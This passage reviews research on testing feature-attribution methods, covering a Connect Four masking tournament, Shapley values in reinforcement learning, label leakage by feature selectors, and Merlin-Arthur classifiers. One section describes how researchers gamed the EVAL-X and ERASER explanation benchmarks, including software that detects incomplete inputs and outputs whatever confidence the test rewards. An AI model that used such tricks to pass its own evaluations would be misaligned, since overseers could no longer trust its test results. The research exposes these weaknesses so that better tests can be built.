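The network learned by playing against itself, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss and −2 for an illegal move. It outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each of the seven columns, and a value, which estimates how the game will end. On each turn of training, the software drew a share $p$ at random between zero and a maximum, then hid the colours of $\lfloor pt \rfloor$ randomly chosen pieces, where $t$ is the number of pieces on the board.

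Wäldchen and colleagues trained three agents, each with a different maximum share of colours hidden. The maximum was 0% for FI (full information), 50% for PI-50 (partial information) and 100% for PI-100. They tested the agents in 1,000 games at each of three levels against Monte Carlo tree search, a program that picks its move by simulating many games from the current position. They also counted how often each agent's top-ranked move was the best one in a single game between two programs that play perfectly.

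| Agent | Wins against 500 simulations | 1,000 simulations | 2,000 simulations | Best moves found, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FI | 97% | 94% | 91% | 39 |
| PI-50 | 79% | 66% | 50% | 39 |
| PI-100 | 68% | 47% | 33% | 29 |

The researchers chose PI-50 for the tournament. None of them could beat it, but the table shows that training it for hidden colours made it play worse. The tournament therefore compares explanations of a network that is clearly weaker than one a developer would build just to win.

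The test also assumes that PI-50 plays better when more colours are visible, but an agent used to missing colours might do worse when it sees them all. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore hid random colours and measured play against the tree search, against the agent itself with a full view, and against a perfect program. No agent beat the perfect program, so for those games they counted how many turns the game lasted.

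FI and PI-50 got worse almost steadily as more colours were hidden. With all of them hidden, FI fell towards the level of random play, which lasts about 12 turns against the perfect program, while PI-50 stayed above that level. PI-100 was less suitable because it lasted slightly longer against the perfect program when more colours were hidden.

### One turn, step by step

1. The network receives the full board. Its most probable column is the move to explain.
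2. The attribution method scores every entry of the three grids for its effect on the probability of that move.
3. For each piece, the software adds the absolute values of its scores in the red and blue grids. It ignores the free grid and all free fields.
4. The software reveals the colours of the half of the pieces with the highest sums, rounding up, and hides the rest.
5. The same network receives this partial board and draws a column at random according to its new probabilities.

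The other team then does the same with its own method. The player has no memory, so it can't use colours it saw on earlier turns.

Wäldchen and colleagues show a position in which the opponent is about to complete a line. When PI-50 sees the full board, it blocks in the second column. When the colours it sees are chosen by LRP or at random, it moves elsewhere and leaves the opponent a win. The other methods reveal enough for it to block.

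The random draw in step 5 adds noise, but without it two deterministic methods would repeat the same game a thousand times. Step 4 ignores most of the information in an attribution, so two methods that put the same pieces in the top half will play identically, no matter how differently they rank those pieces.

Step 3 affects the methods differently. A red piece has a zero in the blue grid, and LRP's basic rule passes no relevance to an input of zero. The plain gradient can give that entry a large score, because the probability of the move might change quickly if the entry rose above zero. The gradient's sum for a red piece therefore includes the network's sensitivity to a colour that the piece doesn't have.

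The budget of one half is meant to keep the number of hidden pieces on every board within the range used to train PI-50. With 11 pieces on the board, the masker hides 5, which is also the maximum in training. With 10 pieces, it still hides 5, but the training formula gives at most 4 unless $p$ is exactly one half. One extra hidden piece probably matters little.

### A competitor that searches for the best pieces

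Six of the entrants are methods from the first section: the gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, LRP with the ε-rule, deep Taylor decomposition and DeepSHAP. Two others serve as reference points, one revealing the whole board and the other revealing random pieces.

The ninth entrant looks directly for a small set of pieces that preserves the network's move. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of that move when the network knows only the colours in the set $S$, and let $D$ be the set of all pieces. The aim is to find

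$$S^* = \arg\min_{|S|\le k}\bigl(v(D)-v(S)\bigr)^2.$$

Trying every set soon becomes impractical, since there are 184,756 ways to choose half of 20 pieces and about 138 billion ways to choose half of 40. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore allow colours to be partly visible. Each piece gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights may add up to at most $k$. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm then adjusts the weights. At each step it uses the gradient to find up to $k$ pieces that would reduce the error most, and moves the weights part of the way towards revealing exactly those pieces. The weights after 50 steps are the attribution. Many of them often end up at exactly 1, and the software breaks these ties at random.

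PI-50 never trained on partly visible colours, such as a piece that is 40% red, so using them brings back the problem of unfamiliar inputs that the design was meant to avoid. The player almost always chooses the right move from the partly visible board, but sometimes chooses another after the software rounds each piece to either shown or hidden.

### The results

Every pair of entrants played 1,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win for each side. Slides by Wäldchen and colleagues give the exact results. Each number below is the percentage score of the entrant on the left against the entrant at the top.

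| | DeepSHAP | Guided backprop. | Frank-Wolfe | Gradient | LRP | Deep Taylor | SmoothGrad | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 73.7 | 74.7 | 70.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 77.4 | 88.7 | 93.5 |
| DeepSHAP | | 49.8 | 49.9 | 57.3 | 60.9 | 56.7 | 74.2 | 87.1 |
| Guided backprop. | | | 49.6 | 57.9 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 76.5 | 86.1 |
| Frank-Wolfe | | | | 58.7 | 60.4 | 58.6 | 74.2 | 84.8 |
| Gradient | | | | | 51.2 | 50.2 | 68.6 | 81.9 |
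| LRP | | | | | | 47.2 | 67.7 | 81.0 |
| Deep Taylor | | | | | | | 68.1 | 80.5 |
| SmoothGrad | | | | | | | | 67.6 |

DeepSHAP, guided backpropagation and Frank-Wolfe perform best, with almost equal results. The gradient, LRP and deep Taylor follow, and SmoothGrad beats only random choice. Over 1,000 independent games between equal opponents, the standard error of the score is at most 1.6 percentage points. Whenever one of the top three methods plays one of the next three, the score is more than four standard errors from 50%. Deep Taylor's small advantage over LRP could be chance.

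The player draws its columns at random, so it can still make illegal moves. These occurred in up to 6% of the games in a pairing.

All the methods clearly beat random choice, but even the top methods lose about 70–75% of the time to a player that sees the full board. Some of this gap must come from hiding half of the colours, whichever half is hidden, and nobody knows how well a player could do with the best possible half.

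Frank-Wolfe tries to preserve the network's own move in the current position, whether or not that move is good, and doesn't always succeed because it relies on approximations. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore give it too much credit when they say that it optimises directly for winning and that it is impressive for DeepSHAP and guided backpropagation to match it.

They suggest that SmoothGrad did badly because its noisy copies of the board are not valid positions. The noise can make a Connect Four field 13% red, which never happens in a real game, whereas a slightly noisy photograph still looks like a photograph. The method does better on images, where *Playing the network backward* (2026) found it ahead of the plain gradient on all six measures. SmoothGrad's last place is therefore weak evidence of how it would do outside board games.

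### Two checks on the ranking

In one check, the player saw only the colours each method selected and faced PI-50, which had a full view. The researchers varied the share of colours hidden from the player. With a better method, the player's win rate should fall more slowly as more colours are hidden. The results agreed with those of the tournament, which suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on hiding exactly half the colours. However, the check used the same player and the same way of selecting pieces as the tournament, so it provides little independent evidence.

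The other check uses positions where the right explanation seems obvious. The network finds an available winning move 99% of the time, and such a move is naturally explained by the three pieces it completes into a line. Wäldchen and colleagues let the agent play against itself and collected 500 final positions in which it was at least 90% sure of the winning move. They counted how many of each method's three top-scoring pieces belonged to the winning line, or to any of the lines if the move completed several.

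DeepSHAP and guided backpropagation did well here too, but the rest of the ranking changed. The gradient and LRP, which were in the middle group of the tournament, were also much better at this task than Shapley values estimated by sampling. Frank-Wolfe, one of the tournament's leaders, was generally worse than the sampled Shapley values. With a small limit $k$, it tended to find either all three pieces or none, and it often chose pieces that suggested the right move for a different reason. For instance, the winning column might also block an opponent's threat, so revealing the threat would lead to the same move. With a large $k$, so many pieces tied at the maximum that the top three were largely a matter of chance.

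In such a position, Frank-Wolfe's choice of pieces is as useful as the winning line for getting the player to move well, but it may be wrong as an explanation of why the network moved there. However, the check covers only the easiest decision in the game, which is completing a line. Most moves don't complete one, and for those nobody has a list of the pieces that the network relied on.

### Why sampled Shapley values did poorly

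An agent that accepts partial boards makes it possible to compute Shapley values without inventing replacement values. But every random order starts with nearly all colours hidden, and PI-50 never trained on such boards.

Wäldchen and colleagues therefore introduced partial Shapley values, which count a piece's contribution only when enough other pieces are already visible. If the requirement is half of the $t$ pieces, the formula is

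$$\phi_i^{\text{partial}} = \frac{1}{t!}\sum_{\pi:\,|P_i^\pi|\ge t/2}\bigl(v(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^\pi)\bigr),$$

where $P_i^\pi$ is the set of pieces that come before piece $i$ in the order $\pi$. Interchangeable pieces still get equal scores, and a piece that never changes the output still gets zero. But the scores no longer have additive completeness. If the probability jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as half the pieces are visible, whichever they are, every piece gets a score of zero.

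Partial Shapley values can distinguish the both-needed and either-suffices models from the first section, which ordinary Shapley values cannot. With three features, the formula counts a feature only when it comes last in the order. In the both-needed model, features 1 and 2 each add 1 when they come last, which happens in a third of the orders, so the scores are (1/3, 1/3, 0). In the either-suffices model, the last feature never adds anything, so the scores are (0, 0, 0). This also means that a useful feature scores 0 if another feature can always replace it.

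The figure of about 26,500 samples per score, from the first section, comes from the formula

$$N = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} \approx 26{,}500$$

where $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is the permitted error and $\delta = 0.01$ the chance of exceeding it. This formula assumes that contributions vary over a range of 1. A piece can lower the probability of a move as well as raise it, so the range is 2 and the guaranteed error is really 0.02. Even so, the standard error is at most about 0.006, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the poor results.

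The partial values found at least two pieces of the winning line in at least 75% of the positions. Picking three pieces at random from a board of 20, where three pieces form the line, would do so only about 5% of the time. Still, DeepSHAP, guided backpropagation, LRP and the gradient did much better with a tiny fraction of the computation. The tournament did not include sampled Shapley values.

Shapley values over all orders did worse than partial ones for both PI-50 and PI-100. Wäldchen and colleagues found that PI-100's policy was essentially random in many positions when the network saw less than half the colours. With so little information there is often no clearly best move, and training only weakly encouraged the network to spread its probabilities evenly then. As a result, contributions from the early part of each order are mostly noise.

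This is a good explanation for why the full Shapley values did poorly, but it doesn't cover the partial values, which leave out the boards where most colours are hidden and still lost to methods that need less compute. Redundancy may be part of the reason. When a move completes two lines at once, either line is enough to justify it, so the pieces in one line add little if the other is already visible.

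Wäldchen and colleagues suggest training with Q-learning, which estimates how good each move is instead of learning move probabilities directly. An agent with almost no information could then give a cautious estimate, such as an even chance of winning. For classifiers, they suggest adding an "I don't know" answer that scores better than a wrong one.

### Explaining a move and explaining a result

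Basing the attribution on a value function would also change what it explains. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows this with noughts and crosses. The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and the value function always predicts 0. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block. Every square has a Shapley value of zero, including the two with those marks, because the prediction is 0 whatever the agent knows. But an agent that couldn't see those marks might fail to block and lose the game.

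Beechey and colleagues distinguish between explaining what an agent predicts, what it does and how well it performs. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), a self-driving car follows road signs to its destination. It receives a reward of −1 for each step and +10 for arriving. If the car can't see the arrow on a sign, it turns left or right at random.

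At the first junction the arrow points right, but both turns lead to equally short routes. Seeing the arrow raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, so its score for behaviour is 0.5. The car can expect a total of 8 either way, so the arrow's score for performance is 0. At the second junction a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The arrow's score for behaviour is again 0.5, but the expected total is 9 with the arrow and 4 (the average of 9 and −1) without it, so its score for performance is 5.

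The two kinds of score can differ even when the behaviour being explained is the choice of the best action. In one of the small grid worlds in the 2023 paper, an agent's horizontal position contributes more than its vertical position to the probability of the best move. But both positions contribute equally to performance, because knowing only the horizontal position also makes the worst move more likely.

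In the Connect Four tournament, the attribution methods explain the network's behaviour by scoring pieces on how they affect the probability of one move, but the tournament ranks the methods by performance. Suppose two columns are equally good and a few pieces make the network favour one. A method that reveals those pieces correctly explains the network's preference, but uses part of its budget on information that doesn't help the player win.

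A masker could also ignore the network, use a perfect Connect Four program to find the most dangerous threats, and reveal those. It might well win the tournament, although its choices would give no information about how the network works. Counting how often the player chooses the same move as it would with the full board would test behaviour more directly, but even a high count wouldn't prove that the revealed pieces were the network's original reasons.

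### What a partly blinded agent should do

Both kinds of explanation depend on what the agent does when it lacks some information. Beechey and colleagues consider retraining the agent on partial inputs, or marking missing features with a special value. They reject both as general methods for explaining an existing agent. A retrained agent may follow a different strategy from the original, and without suitable training a network has no reason to treat a special value as "unknown". Their own solution averages the original agent's behaviour over all the situations that fit what is known, weighted by how often the agent meets them:

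$$\mu(s_C, a) = \mathbb E\bigl[\pi(S,a)\mid S_C = s_C\bigr].$$

Here $\pi(S,a)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $S$, and $s_C$ stands for the known features. This policy has the smallest mean squared difference from the original of all policies that use only those features.

Wäldchen and colleagues mark hidden colours with a special value and train their network with it, so the network learns what a hidden colour means. The policy it learns for a partial board can still differ from the average of its policies on the full boards that fit. Suppose three equally likely boards fit the visible colours, and with full information the agent would play left on two of them and right on the third. The average policy plays left two times out of three and right otherwise. A trained agent might play in the centre, if that is safe on all three boards. This makes it the better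 player for a contest, but its move on the partial board is weaker evidence of how it would play on a full one.

The average is also well defined when nearly everything is hidden, where PI-100's policy broke down. Computing it exactly is too slow for large problems, and exact Shapley values require it for every set of features. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains one network to predict the average from partial inputs and another to predict the Shapley values. The same approach might give better Shapley values for Connect Four, because its training target doesn't require a best move to exist.

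### How far the result reaches

The tournament used one game, one trained agent and one budget. The small standard errors cover only variation across games played by the same network, and a retrained network might favour different methods. Wäldchen and colleagues say their approach so far works only for certain abstract games, and that real tasks with many redundant inputs would be a challenge. They recommend it mainly for evaluating attribution methods. For that purpose, the strongest result is that DeepSHAP and guided backpropagation did well in the tournament and in both checks. The rankings of the gradient, LRP and Frank-Wolfe depend on whether the task is to win games or to find the winning line.

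In the later *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024), people compared attribution methods in pairs, and a statistical model ranked the methods from their choices. C-LIME, a variant of LIME, ranked first and L-SHAP, a Shapley-based method, ranked last on both perceived faithfulness and preference. PartitionSHAP ranked between them, and only the difference between first and last was statistically significant. Participants judged how faithful an explanation looked and lost nothing if they were wrong, whereas a masker in Connect Four can lose the game by hiding the wrong piece.

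## Can a method score well without showing what mattered?

Suppose a flawless classifier distinguishes photographs of cats and dogs, and a program must explain each answer by revealing a single pixel. The program reveals the top-left pixel for every cat and the top-right pixel for every dog. A second model, the evaluator, learns to predict the animal from the revealed pixel. It reaches 100% accuracy, even though both corners contain only background, because the pixel's position alone identifies the animal.

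Researchers call it encoding, or label leakage, when the choice of which features to show gives away the answer, whatever their values. This is a problem for any test that scores attribution methods by what someone can predict or do with the revealed features, including the Connect Four tournament.

### How selectors learn a code

Ordinary training can produce a method that signals the label through its choice of features, without anyone designing the code. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that train two networks together. A selector picks features for each input, and a predictor guesses the label from them. Training rewards the pair for correct guesses and for showing few features. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution for the pair shows at most one feature per input.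 In a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, for example, a single visible pixel has 784 possible positions, and only ten are needed to signal the digit.

L2X, a method of this type, came close to that solution on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its predictor classified 96.0% of the images correctly from one pixel of each, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw the whole image.

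A selector can also hide an important feature by encoding its value in the choice of which other important features to show. For a patient with chest pain, troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, might determine which other evidence matters: a heart scan if the level is abnormal, a chest X-ray if it is normal. If the selector shows the scan for the first group and the X-ray for the second, the predictor can infer whether troponin is abnormal without seeing it. Jethani and colleagues generated three datasets with this kind of switch. L2X and INVASE, which also trains the selector and predictor together, revealed the switch in only 24–62% of cases, though it mattered in all of them.

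### An evaluator that can't learn the code

Giving the selected features to a new model doesn't solve the problem if that model trains on the same selections. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), an earlier test by Hooker and colleagues, trains its model this way, so the model can learn the code as easily as the original predictor did. A classifier trained only on complete images avoids this problem, but it hasn't been trained on images with most of their pixels missing.

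Jethani and colleagues' evaluator, EVAL-X, trains on random selections. For each training example, the software flips a coin $r_i$ for every feature and hides those that come up 0. With $m(x,r)$ for the resulting partial input, the evaluator $q$ maximises

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb E_{r}\bigl[\log q(y \mid m(x,r))\bigr].$$

The coin flips don't depend on the image, so the top-left pixel is visible as often for dogs as for cats. The pattern of visible pixels therefore carries no information about the label during training, and the evaluator can do no better than learn how likely each label is given the visible values. When it is later given only the top-left pixel of a cat, its prediction is little better than a guess.

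The MNIST results show how much of each method's accuracy came from the partnership between selector and predictor.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

REAL-X is Jethani and colleagues' own method, and its predictor trains on random selections, as EVAL-X does. Two radiologists also ranked the selections of four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the other three methods averaged between 2.29 and 3.57.

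EVAL-X may also misjudge small selections. Its training shows or hides each pixel with equal probability, so nearly every MNIST training example shows between 340 and 450 of the 784 pixels, and an image with one visible pixel is off-manifold for the evaluator too. L2X's 11.4% is about what guessing among ten digits would give, and one pixel could hardly support much more. But a selection of 20 or 30 pixels may score badly because the evaluator was never trained on so few. Training would cover small selections better if it first drew the share of hidden features at random, as in the training of the Connect Four agents.

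A method that omits the switch can also score almost as well on EVAL-X accuracy as one that includes it. In one of the generated datasets, L2X left the switch out in three quarters of cases and REAL-X never did, yet EVAL-X was right 68.4% of the time with L2X's selections and 68.6% with REAL-X's. The two methods differed more in area under the ROC curve (0.742 for L2X and 0.774 for REAL-X), which measures how well the evaluator's probabilities separate the two classes.

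Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, try to prevent the code while keeping joint training. Their software fills hidden features with random draws from the data instead of zeros, so the predictor can't easily tell which features are hidden. They found no leakage in their experiments, but they are wrong to argue that leakage is impossible once the altered inputs have the same distribution as real ones. Suppose the data are pairs of fair coin tosses and the label is the second coin. The selector always hides the second coin, and hides the first only when the two differ. Each hidden coin is replaced with a fresh toss. The altered pairs have the same distribution as real ones, but the first coin now matches the label 75% of the time, even though the two were unrelated in the original data.

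### Hiding the evidence against

Selecting features by what their values suggest is a problem even when no selector was trained for the test. Most attribution methods explain one class at a time, giving high scores to features that raise its probability and low scores to features that reduce it. A test that reveals only the highest-scoring features therefore hides the evidence against the class. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows the consequences.

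Suppose two diagnoses are equally likely, and each of three independent symptoms points to the correct one with probability 0.7. A doctor who sees all three symptoms and follows the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Now suppose a program that knows the correct diagnosis reveals only the symptoms that point to it. There is at least one such symptom in 97.3% of cases, so the doctor seems to be right far more often than the evidence allows. EVAL-X would also give the program an inflated score, because it should have learned to treat a visible symptom as evidence for the diagnosis it points to.

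This gain disappears if the program supports the model's predicted diagnosis instead. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath prove that a selection computed without the true label can't, on average, predict the label better than the full set of features. Such a selection can still mislead in a single case. When two symptoms point to one diagnosis and the third points to the other, the majority diagnosis has a probability of 70%, but a doctor who sees only the first two would put it at 84%.

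They tested seven methods that explain one class, including LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad, on electrocardiograms, photographs of the retina and hospital discharge notes. On all three datasets, when the methods explained the true label, many of them selected features that gave better predictions than the full set did. Part of this could be an error in the evaluator, which may have learned to handle small selections better than large ones. But the gain over the full-feature score was smaller for methods that provably can't leak on average, which suggests that leakage was the main cause.

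Their correction is to value a set of features by how closely it reproduces the model's probabilities for all classes. The characteristic function is

$$v(S) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x_S)\bigr),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. In the two-to-one case, revealing one supporting symptom is ideal because it gives exactly 70%, while revealing both supporting symptoms overshoots. SHAP-KL estimates the Shapley values of this function, and FastSHAP-KL trains a network to output them directly. Each has a counterpart that explains only the predicted class. The scores below are areas under an insertion curve that tracks the log-probability of the true label, so values closer to zero are better.

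| Method | What it explains | Electrocardiograms | Retinas | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-S | Predicted class | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| SHAP-KL | All classes | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP | Predicted class | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| FastSHAP-KL | All classes | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |

The correction clearly helped on the electrocardiograms and helped FastSHAP a lot on the retinas, but both corrected versions did slightly worse on the discharge notes. In theory the best possible method for this score considers all classes, but SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL don't optimise the score directly. The firmer lesson for test designers is to keep the true labels away from the attribution methods. Explaining a single class is still reasonable when the question is about that class, such as which parts of a molecule make it likely to stop bacteria from growing.

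### Does a Connect Four masker have the same flaw?

In the Connect Four tournament, the masker explains the move that the network prefers when it sees the full board, which is much like explaining a predicted class. A masker could reveal the pieces that favour this move and hide an opponent's threat elsewhere. Doing so hurts the masker's team if the move is a blunder, because the player will probably repeat it, but may help if the move is good. The player picks its column at random according to the network's probabilities, so if the partial board raises a good move's probability from 70% to 90%, the player makes that move more often than it would with the full board.

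Several details of the tournament limit this advantage. The software ranks pieces by the absolute size of their scores, so it may also reveal a piece that strongly reduces the move's probability. Frank-Wolfe's objective also penalises overshooting the full-board probability. The player trained on randomly hidden colours, so it could not learn a private code with any masker. All the methods lost clearly to the full board, but one-sided selection may still have helped them by less than hiding half the colours hurt. Comparing the preferred move's probability on the full and partial boards would test this directly. If a method regularly raises that probability, some of its wins may come from making the player overconfident.

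### Raising EVAL-X scores on purpose

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, set out to get high EVAL-X scores with explanations that ignore how the classifier works. They used film reviews and a classifier that was right 92.5% of the time. Their program takes only the verdict, positive or negative, from the classifier, then finds the words in the review that are most typical of that verdict in the training data.

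| Words shown | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

Hsia and colleagues count a drop of more than 10% from the classifier's accuracy as detection, a cut-off they chose. By that standard, the program passes with 10 or more words. Someone with access to the evaluator can do even better by searching each review for a single word that produces the desired verdict. Without that access, the researchers trained four imitations of the evaluator and chose words by combining their votes. This method needed 50 words to pass and reached 91.0% with 100.

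EVAL-X detects arbitrary codes such as the cat and dog pixels. It doesn't detect the film-review program because the words that program selects are real evidence, as "superb" suggests a positive review. But most reviews contain some positive and some negative words, and the classifier's prediction determines which kind the evaluator receives. Much of the 92.4% therefore comes from the classifier's prediction, which is based on the whole review. A simple control would be to run the same program with the opposite prediction. If the evaluator's output matches that reversed prediction almost as often, its score measures how well the selected words determine its output.

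The experiment also distinguishes finding words that predict the label from finding words the classifier relied on. EVAL-X estimates only how well the revealed words predict the label, whichever classifier is under study, so a method can score well even if the classifier relied on other words.

### Masks that draw their own picture

Deletion and insertion tests, among others, give the original classifier inputs with parts missing. Because these tests don't retrain the classifier, it can't learn a code, but it may still respond to the shape of the mask.

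Macdonald and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a classifier's answer at "bird" when random noise replaces all the others. All four versions of their search produced a mask shaped like a bird's head that wasn't in the photograph. The selected pixels could all be black, and a black patch surrounded by noise has a clear outline. Wäldchen and colleagues, who reproduce the example, call such a mask a superstimulus. It would score extremely well in a test that keeps the selected pixels and randomises the rest, because the search optimises what the test measures. A plain gradient map of the photograph showed no such head.

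The outline of the head is visible because the noise around the black patch doesn't depend on the patch's pixels. Replacement values drawn to fit the visible pixels would mostly be black too, so the outline would vanish, but nobody can draw such values exactly for photographs. Another option is to train the evaluator on randomly masked images, but an evaluator trained only on scattered pixels has seen almost no solid, head-shaped patches, so it might also respond to the shape.

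Hsia and colleagues used the same weakness to manipulate ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. ERASER gives one score for how confident the classifier remains when it is given only the highlighted words, and another for how far its confidence falls when it is given only the others. They added a detector that recognises both kinds of incomplete text, and the software then outputs whatever confidence the benchmark rewards. Complete texts still go to the original classifier, so their predictions and explanations don't change. For randomly highlighted words in film reviews, the sum of the two scores, which can't exceed 1, rose from −0.05 to 0.77. The best unmanipulated method, LIME, had 0.37.

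### Choosing features one at a time

All the selectors so far look at the whole input before they choose, so their choice can depend on values they don't reveal. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding as a conditional dependence, in which the choice of features still helps predict the label once the revealed values are known. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, define label leakage similarly and add feature leakage, where the choice gives away hidden values. They prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values it reveals.

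One of their examples has two independent bits, and the label is their sum.

| First bit | Second bit | Sum | What the selector shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | First bit |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Second bit |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Second bit |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Anyone who knows this scheme can name the sum every time after seeing at most one bit. An evaluator trained on random selections hasn't learned the scheme, but a different one works with that evaluator. The selector shows both bits when they are equal and neither when they differ. When the evaluator sees neither bit, it predicts 1, the most likely sum, and this is always correct because the selector hides both bits only when the sum is 1. Together, the selector and evaluator make perfect predictions from one bit on average, although a selector that didn't signal the sum through its choice of bits would always need to show both.

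This example helps settle a disagreement about REAL-X. Ellinson and colleagues list it among the methods that avoid leakage, because its predictor can't learn a code from the selector, but Oosterhuis and colleagues found that it leaks. Using ten binary features, they calculated the highest accuracy any selector could reach without leakage for each number of features shown. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded that limit. REAL-X's predictor uses only the values of the features it is given, but its selector has access to every feature and can choose ones that happen to lead the predictor to the right answer.

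Oosterhuis and colleagues' method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), starts with every feature hidden. It reveals one feature at a time, using the values revealed so far to choose the next feature or stop, much as a doctor orders tests one by one. It never hides a revealed feature again. Because each choice depends only on visible values, hidden values can't affect the selection. In the experiment with ten features, SUWR came close to the limit without exceeding it.

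SUWR's drawback is that it must choose its first feature before seeing any of the input, so it starts with the same feature every time or draws it from the same probabilities. If it may show only one feature and the features can take any combination of values, it can't adapt to the input at all. This did little harm on small images of clothing, where SUWR needed six patches of nine pixels to reach an accuracy that a method showing the same patches for every image hadn't reached with ten. In a photograph of an animal that could be anywhere in the frame, the first few patches may reveal nothing useful.

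Every attribution method in the first section uses the whole input to choose what to reveal, so none of them can meet this condition in general. A radiologist who points to a shadow on a scan also fails it, because the choice of where to point depends on the rest of the image. Pointing is often helpful because of that dependence. The condition is right for a claim that a prediction rests on the revealed features alone, but too strict for judging an explanation meant to direct someone's attention.

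### A helpful selector and a hostile one

Another design lets the selector see everything but adds an opponent. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) use three players. Merlin selects features to help a classifier, Arthur, name the correct class. Morgana selects features from the same inputs to make Arthur name a wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which of them made a selection and may answer "don't know".

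If corner pixels signal "cat" or "dog", Morgana can reveal the top-right pixel of a cat image, and Arthur will answer "dog". To avoid such mistakes, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to both corners, which makes the corners useless to Merlin. Merlin does better by revealing a feature that Morgana can't find in a dog image, such as a cat's ear.

Two rates, both measurable on test data, describe the result. Completeness is the probability that Arthur names the correct class from Merlin's selection. Soundness is the probability that Morgana fails to make Arthur name a wrong class. If Arthur answers "don't know", Morgana has failed. Arthur could therefore reach perfect soundness by always answering "don't know", so neither rate means much without the other.

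The guarantee concerns a third quantity, precision. Take the feature that Merlin selects from one image and look at all the images that contain it. Precision is the share of them that belong to the same class as the first, averaged over Merlin's selections. If completeness is at least $1-\varepsilon_c$ and soundness at least $1-\varepsilon_s$ in each of two classes, then

$$\text{precision} \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon_c-\frac{(\kappa/\alpha)\,\varepsilon_s}{1-\varepsilon_c+(\kappa/\alpha)\,\varepsilon_s/B}.$$

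$B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. $\alpha$ measures how often Morgana finds a misleading feature relative to how often Merlin finds a helpful one, among images where one exists. If Morgana searches badly, soundness looks better than it is.

The remaining number, $\kappa$, accounts for an unusual kind of dataset. Suppose one class has six images that each show a different fruit, plus one image that shows six different fish. The other class has six images that each show a different one of those fish, plus one image that shows all six fruits. Every fruit and every fish appears once in each class, so no single fruit or fish is evidence for either class. Merlin can still use any fruit to signal the first class and any fish to signal the second. This strategy fails or can be exploited in only two of the 14 images, so completeness and soundness are both high although the precision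 is 50%. For this dataset, $\kappa$ is 6.

With 95% completeness, 99% soundness and classes of equal size, the guaranteed precision is 94% if $\kappa/\alpha$ is 1, 85% if it is 10, and 44% if it is 100. Nobody can currently check that $\kappa$ is small for a real dataset. In tests with pairs of MNIST digits, the bound with $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ both set to 1 was always below the measured precision. It was close to the measured precision for large selections and far below it for very small ones.

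In the most informative experiment, the researchers trained a system on census records to accept only men and penalised Merlin for revealing a person's sex. Merlin could show one feature per person. Without Morgana, it learned to show education for men and working hours for women, so the choice of feature encoded sex, as in the cat and dog example but in a realistic setting. When training also demanded soundness, Merlin went back to revealing sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty stopped this, but accuracy then fell to 45%, so the system no longer discriminated successfully. The researchers had removed marital status and family relationship from the data. When these were included, Merlin could use them to signal sex, and Morgana couldn't prevent this because they really are correlated with sex.

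Merlin and Morgana don't test an attribution of an existing classifier, because Arthur has to train with both. But Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use a separate Morgana to check a company's hiring system. The check would be reliable only if the auditor's Morgana searched about as well as the company's Merlin.

### From pixels to concepts

Games of this kind are hard to train on large images, and scattered pixels are hard for people to interpret. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) first converts each image into scores for a list of concepts. For photographs, the scores come from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Merlin and Morgana each select 32 concepts, and Arthur sees only those. The table compares this method with a version that selects pixels.

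| Images | Completeness, pixels | Soundness, pixels | Completeness, concepts | Soundness, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 15.3% | 96.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 35.1% | 99.7% | 67.0% | 99.9% |
| COCOLogic (rules about objects) | 42.6% | 97.7% | 75.4% | 97.9% |

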